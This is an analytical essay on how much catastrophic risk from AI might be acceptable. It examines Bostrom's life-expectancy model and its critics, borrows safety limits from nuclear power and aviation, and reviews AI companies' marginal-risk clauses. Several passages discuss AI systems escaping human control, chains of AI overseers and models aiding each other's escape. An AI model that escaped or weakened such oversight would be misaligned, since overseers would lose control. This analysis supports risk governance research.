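In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom uses ordinary mortality to argue for accepting some AI risk. He compares developing AI to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette critics often mention. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

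The argument is based on a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist matter. In an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might live later matter too, so extinction would be far worse than the deaths of those it killed.

In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone, m₀ the yearly death rate without it, and m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ represent the quality of life before and after. If death rates are constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate, so a launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

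x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The American rate at 20 is 0.0714% a year, according to Arias and colleagues, and at that rate people would live 1,400 years on average. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

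If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, Bostrom puts the break-even risk at 67%.

These thresholds are averages, and the break-even risk varies with age. If a successful launch would add 20 years of life, someone with 60 years left breaks even at a 25% risk, because 20 is a quarter of the 80 years they would then have. Someone with 10 years left breaks even at 67%. The table applies the same formula to the American life expectancies above.

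| Age | Break-even risk if AI adds 5 years | If AI adds 20 years | If life expectancy becomes 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | 27% | 96% |
| 60 | 17% | 46% | 98% |
| 80 | 35% | 68% | 99% |

A 10% risk would therefore not be worth taking for the 25-year-old if AI added only five years, but it would be for the other two. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that sick and poor people also have more reason to want an early launch. Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off would generally make the best launch date earlier. Love for children and grandchildren could make it later, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents would roughly cancel this out.

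### How long existing people should wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so a more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when it may be safer. Bostrom models this much as Binder did for humanity's survival, but with an individual's risk of dying in place of the background risk of extinction. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to:

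x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

A life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk from launching AI shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. A starting risk of 10% is below that, so launching immediately is best in this model. In Binder's model, with nearly the same rate of safety progress and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 23 years. The results differ mostly because the first model counts ordinary deaths as a harm of delay.

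Discounting future years of life makes waiting more attractive. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years now, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The break-even risk for launching now or never drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom finds these best waits when the launch risk shrinks by a tenth each year:

| Starting risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with 3% discounting |
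|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Discounting has a much larger effect when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% that shrinks by only 1% a year, it changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

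The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. At the actual death rate, a 10% launch risk that shrinks by a tenth each year would justify waiting nearly five years instead of not waiting at all.

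The young gain the most from waiting. Under the American death rates, and without discounting, a 25-year-old facing that 10% risk would do best to wait about 17 years, when the risk would be under 2%. Waiting would give them about a 96% chance of living until the launch and surviving it, compared with 90% if it happened today. A 60-year-old would do best to wait about two years, and an 80-year-old would want to launch now.

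Bostrom also considers a pause after developers build a system capable enough to launch but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, because researchers can test the actual system. In most of his scenarios, risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. This cuts the risk nearly in half in 16 months, after which progress slows. The best pause is often a few months to a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to build the system first. His advice to move quickly and then pause briefly depends on these assumed rates.

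### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar trade-off between wealth and survival. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is represented by γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

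Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year gains them 10% of their consumption, and the expected loss from the added risk is 1% of six times their consumption, or 6%, so they should continue. But as they get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

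| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4.4% |

When γ is 2, people soon have most of the benefit money can give them, so they stop early. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, and this range is not extreme.

Jones argued in 2016 that restraining growth for the sake of safety could be best, depending on γ. But in his 2024 model, far more risk is acceptable if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, at least if people value each year equally. By the go/no-go formula, an AI that doubled everyone's remaining years would justify a one-time risk of up to 50%, even if it made nobody richer.

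### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. He cares about future generations himself, and the model gives that preference no weight. Bostrom discusses love for relatives, but only for those already alive, so he doesn't address this objection.

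In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. But people can put their own generation first and still care whether there is a next one.

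Even limited concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 22 years and cut the risk to 16%.

Unlike a surgeon, who operates with the patient's consent, a company that launches superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of everyone. Haggstrom faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom's model implies different best launch dates for a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old, so a gain in average life expectancy can't show that both would agree to a launch.

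The argument also assumes that a successful launch would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. It might not produce a cure for ageing, or the people who controlled the cure might not share it. Lowering the odds of such a gain weakens the argument surprisingly little. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of raising life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and otherwise left it unchanged, the break-even risk would still be 77%. With a 1% chance it would be 25%. These figures rely on an average dominated by a small chance of an enormous gain, which is a reason to be wary of them.

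Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would favour a longer wait, because people would have more time to let AI become safer. He considers what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but gives no probability that they will. The formula also assumes that life after the launch is worth living, but a longer life could be worse than a short one if AI served a cruel dictator.

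People may also value very long lives less than the simple model assumes. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. With a typical health economics estimate of how quickly extra years lose value, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93% for a 1,400-year life expectancy, and from 33% to 26% for a gain of 20 years. The result changes much more on the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. A young person would then have a lot to lose from an early launch and much less to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less attractive today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

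Maximising life expectancy is also a doubtful goal. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Bostrom notes that x, the probability of extinction, can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the formula would then justify killing slightly under 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it would leave survivors and a failed launch would not.

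Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. He also said that the 97% is the level of risk up to which life expectancy rises under the model's assumptions, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level. The paper says that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes.

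Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The criticism is partly fair. The paper's caveats are clear, but its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is a much stronger claim than that a launch would raise average life expectancy.

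## Can safety limits set for earlier technologies be applied to AI?

In Nick Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence can be worth a risk of death above 90%. Regulators of power stations and aircraft allow only far smaller risks. They usually decide in advance how much risk a technology may impose on people. Some limit the added risk to a small fraction of the risk people already face (a relative limit), while others cap it at a fixed number (an absolute limit).

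In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals that limit the risk from nuclear plants relative to other risks. The first is that the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The second applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer deaths. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%. The goals are not binding regulations, but they have influenced which safety improvements the NRC requires.

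If accidents kill 1 American in 2,000 each year, the NRC's goal allows a reactor to add a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2 million. Almost all published estimates of the risk from AI are higher. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were the least worried group to give a figure, and their median estimate implies a yearly risk of extinction or lasting collapse of about 1 in 65,000. If everyone died in such an event, each person's risk would be about thirty times what the goal allows for a reactor.

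A relative limit also changes when its baseline does. Taken literally, the NRC's goal allows reactors to be 71% more dangerous now than in 1992, mainly because opioids have raised the accidental death rate.

### Fixed limits in Britain and in aviation

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended it to other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that under British nuclear regulation, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". For workers, HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000.

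Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find the principle vague, and some think it makes companies too cautious.

Over 80 years, the limit for the public of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to 0.8%, close to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament estimated a chance of AI causing extinction that works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is in the middle band. The median AI expert's estimate works out to about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit for the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times the limit for workers.

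The most famous safety limit comes from aviation. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and engineers aimed to get below one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they limited each failure to a hundredth of the target rate, or one in a billion per hour.

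The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) expresses the standard in words: nobody should expect the failure to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total, and a given failure at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening.

A limit of one in a billion applies to one type of failure in one hour of operation, so copying it for AI would allow a much larger total risk. An AI system that ran all year at that rate would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of a given catastrophic failure. If it had 100 ways to fail, the total would be 0.09% a year, or nearly 7% over 80 years. If each of those failures would kill everyone, the 80-year risk would be more than twice the median AI expert's 3% estimate of extinction risk by 2100.

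Aircraft designers must also follow rules that don't depend on probabilities. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), no single failure should prevent a safe flight and landing, and designers usually need to combine at least two protective techniques. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds the same mixture of fixed rules and probabilities in nuclear power, and argues that AI needs fixed rules too. Such rules are hard to apply to AI because nobody can evaluate the parts of an AI system separately, the way an engineer can test a pump or a valve, so it isn't clear what a "single failure" in a neural network would be.

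According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have usually based their risk limits on the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or on the limits in other industries, rather than working them out from first principles. Many have set the same limit for an individual, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Maritime regulators did weigh costs and benefits, and used aviation's revenues to judge how much benefit justifies one death. This method would work poorly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never shows up in a company's revenue.

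### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk do not distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people. To control large accidents, regulators also use frequency-fatality curves, or F-N curves, which plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

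Countries set very different limits on acceptable risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British standard for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. A Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets the same two boundaries at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. HSE sets firm boundaries for individual risk but, as Burnup and Smith note, offers only guidance for accidents that kill groups of people.

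Regulators drew these limits for industrial accidents, but we can extrapolate them to an accident that kills all 8 billion people, which is 8 million times as many as one that kills 1,000. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, we divide the frequency permitted for 1,000 deaths by 8 million. Some curves are steeper because their designers thought one large accident was worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. If a curve requires a hundredfold lower frequency for ten times the deaths, we divide by 8 million twice.

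| Limit for 1,000 deaths | Yearly odds | For 8 billion deaths, in proportion | For 8 billion deaths, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 6 × 10^17 |
| British, acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6 × 10^19 |
| Swiss, unacceptable | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 8 × 10^15 | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |
| Swiss, acceptable | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 8 × 10^17 | 1 in 6 × 10^24 |

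Even the most lenient result, a limit of 1 in 80 billion a year, is very strict. A hazard at that limit would have about a 1 in 6 chance of happening within 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Toby Ord estimates the same chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century.

There are good reasons not to take the extension literally. Ord estimates natural existential risk at about 1 in a million a year, which is some 80,000 times the limit. A technology that removed all natural risk but added a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would make humanity safer and still exceed the limit.

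The limit also doesn't account for benefits. The British standard allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which averages 0.1 deaths a year, and the proportional extension keeps that average. This may be reasonable for moving chemicals by road, but AI could save far more lives than that activity does. If AI did as much good as a million such activities, the same reasoning would allow it a risk of 1 in 80,000 a year. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which is a reason to make the limit stricter than one based only on 8 billion deaths.

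*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the general principle behind the curves, that the larger a possible harm is, the lower the odds at which people should take it seriously. A standard objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block any activity by alleging a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the odds people claim for AI are far from tiny. I see no way to derive a specific limit from that reply, but it is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI risk merely because the stakes are so large.

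### Two risks to everyone

Proving that an AI system met a limit of 1 in 80 billion would be difficult. Physicists have twice had to judge a danger of this kind, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders.

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, physicists asked whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. In the usual version of the story, the physicist Arthur Compton would have called off the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

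The story may not be true. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls it apocryphal and gives the number as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher. It also presents the number as Compton and his colleagues' estimated upper bound on the danger, not as the most danger he was willing to impose.

Particle colliders such as the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics worried that a collision might create a black hole, a clump of "strange matter" that converted the Earth into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spread through the universe. The main reassurance is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived.

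An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to estimate that the risk from strange matter was less than 2 in a billion per year of RHIC's operation. Physicists never published a probability for the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference.

### When the argument is less reliable than the answer

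Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the chance of disaster *if the argument for it is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, that adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

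A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

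The strange-matter analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one was about 0.3%, far more than 2 in a billion. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety argument left out survivorship bias. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. People who reject the anthropic shadow may doubt that this was an error, but the experts who approved the collider had not considered the question.

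Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. If the limit were an average of 1,000 deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the LHC's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such confidence.

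Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. There is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so keeping hold of it seems equally likely to do so. They also accept that their own paper might be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises a one-in-a-billion risk estimate to about one in 10 million.

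A safety case is less likely to be wrong if it rests on several independent arguments, because all of them would have to fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear the black holes it might create. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got trapped in the Earth without destroying it. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly destroy the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

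The chance that a safety argument is flawed matters most when someone claims that an AI system is extremely safe. A developer might think there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if its safety argument were flawed. To show that the system met the limit of 1 in 80 billion, the argument would then need less than a 1 in 80 million chance of being flawed. Allowing for this chance hardly changes a risk estimate of 10%, and it lowers an estimate close to 100%. For example, if someone is certain of extinction, but there is a 20% chance that their argument is wrong and that the risk is then only 10%, the overall risk is 82%.

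### The Compton constant and limits for AI

Tegmark later turned from colliders to AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, he and his colleagues propose that developers estimate the probability that a powerful AI system will escape human control, which they call the Compton constant. They study chains of AI systems, starting with a trusted one, in which each system oversees a more capable one, and try to calculate how often such a chain would fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work among promising ways to assess loss of control.

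The Compton constant describes the risk from one attempt, so the total risk grows if developers repeat the process with each new generation of AI. At three in a million per attempt, the risk of losing control over 80 years would be 0.024% with one attempt a year and about 0.3% with one a month.

A Compton constant is an estimate of risk, and a government would still need to decide how high a value to accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for numerical limits on extinction risk, as in nuclear power, and for requiring developers to show that they meet them.

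Koessler and colleagues propose using such limits less directly. They want companies to use risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm is allowed to be, to help choose capability thresholds, which state what an AI system can do before its developer must add safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns what people care about, and setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

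Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety limit allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. If 50 groups attempt one each year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the yearly chance without the model is about 0.005%. A model that tripled each group's chance would raise this to 0.015%, which is the most the limit allows, so the capability threshold should be a tripling of each group's chance. But if there were 500 groups, the same model would add ten times the permitted risk. Intelligence agencies may know roughly how many groups there are, while the developer knows what the model can do, so neither can set the threshold alone.

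The total risk a limit allows also depends on what the limit covers. American rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. For AI, a limit of 1 in a million for each model would allow a total of about 1 in 10,000 if companies released 100 models.

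AI companies' current rules rarely include a probability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes risk thresholds as a direct measure that is hard to apply reliably. It finds that companies have instead converged on thresholds based on whether a model gives substantial help to non-experts. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test models, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or pause its development.

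xAI's framework comes closer to an F-N curve than most. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports, it covers requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That specifies the size of the accident but not how often it may happen, because "non-trivial" could mean one in a million or one in ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, challenges companies in MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* to publish their estimates if they believe the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low.

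### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many companies assess a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats marginal risk as one of the tests for whether a danger belongs in a company's safety framework. This is sensible because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same test to models whose weights anyone can download, but warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model could do later.

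The difficulty is choosing which existing tools to compare a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they mean. With the second baseline, every release can look safe while the total danger keeps growing.

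Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% without AI, and each new model raises it by a tenth over the model before. After 24 releases, the yearly chance is almost 1%, and the chance of at least one attack over 80 years at that rate is about 55%, up from 7.7%. Comparing each model only with the one before would show an increase of a tenth each time, while comparing the 24th model with the world before AI would show a nearly tenfold increase.

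*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new AI systems with existing ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies in older industries usually judge risk against a stable baseline. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall.

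Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's version required especially strong proof, because a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. In principle, two equally dangerous models could therefore each keep the other below the threshold.

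Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could meet that last condition and still lower its own standards a great deal.

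The companies reasonably argue that if terrorists can already get all the help they need from one model, strict safeguards on another may prevent few attacks and put its careful developer at a disadvantage. But Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if terrorists know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The companies must also judge a rival model's abilities and safeguards correctly, often with little information.

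The marginal risk argument is weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%, and the two might also help each other. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only about three to ten leading developers, so a single company's share of the danger is unlikely to be negligible.

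### The limits proposed in November 2026

OpenAI's latest proposal would limit what AI can do relative to people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported on 23 November that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted industry limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

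A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

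Perplexity is much easier to measure than the chance of extinction, and a limit that applied to every developer would remove the excuse that a rival had already gone further. But two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one had better safeguards or more access to the outside world. Developers would still need to estimate the risk to know whether a perplexity limit kept it below 1 in a million or only below 1 in 10.

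## What went wrong when risks were compared in public debate before?

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an estimate of the danger from American reactors and compared it with the danger from meteorites, hurricanes and air crashes. Just over three years later, the agency withdrew its support for the summary that contained the comparison.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No American commercial reactor had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead they drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and branch each time a safety system either works or doesn't. They estimated the chance that a system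 would fail using fault trees, which trace the failure back to pumps, valves and operators with known error rates. Multiplying the chances along a branch gives the probability of one route to an accident, and adding the probabilities of all the routes gives the total probability of an accident.

The team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that is 1 in 200 a year, or a 33% chance of at least one melt over 80 years. But they thought a typical core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so in an American town.

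The executive summary compared the risks using frequency-fatality curves. The curve for reactors lay close to the one for meteorites and far below those for fires, air crashes and earthquakes. According to the summary, other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

The curves left out deaths from cancer years after an accident. Rasmussen's team explained that they had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of other accidents. This was true, but the omission favoured reactors. Elsewhere in the summary, they estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year could cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,000, while the chart showed fewer than ten deaths at the same probability.

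### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the Reactor Safety Study, the agency appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised event trees and fault trees as a substantial advance. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the true uncertainty was much greater than the factor of five either way that the study had stated.

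One reason was that the team had no good way to measure common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance of losing both is about eleven times higher. Lewis and colleagues also found that the team had too little data for many of its estimates and had used some questionable statistics.

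In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Lewis told the agency that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe and should never have been attached to the study. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* said that month that opponents of nuclear energy had received "a psychological boost", although the reviewers had not found that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen's team had estimated.

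An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the figures could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably too pessimistic. Two months after the NRC's statement, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a core melt was about 2%. At ten times that rate, it would have been 18%. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low. But it is not known to have killed anyone, which fits the team's view of a typical core melt. According to an NRC history, the accident revived the study because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns.

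The summary was probably right that reactors were less likely than fires or air crashes to kill many people quickly, since a 10,000-fold gap would still be large after a hundredfold error. The team could have made and defended that modest claim, but the exact multiple depended on probabilities that nobody could estimate precisely.

### Why people don't just count deaths

Even a perfect chart could not have settled whether Americans should accept reactors, and Rasmussen's team said they made no judgement about that. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to answer the question from past behaviour. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between technology's benefits and its deaths by trial and error, so accident records should show how much risk people will accept. He concluded that they accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000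 times greater" than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got much less tidy results than he had. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. The curves crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit. Starr had only four points for involuntary risks, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Another was electric power, which he valued at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that a different method gave only about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary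 risks.

Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control mattered. They objected to deriving an exact number from the accident records, which don't show what people believed about a risk when they took it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people about hazards and found that they judge a hazard by how many deaths they expect, how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it is. People tend to dread hazards that could kill many at once, that they can't control and that others impose on them. Nuclear power has all of these features, so a chart of expected deaths left out much of what worried people about it.

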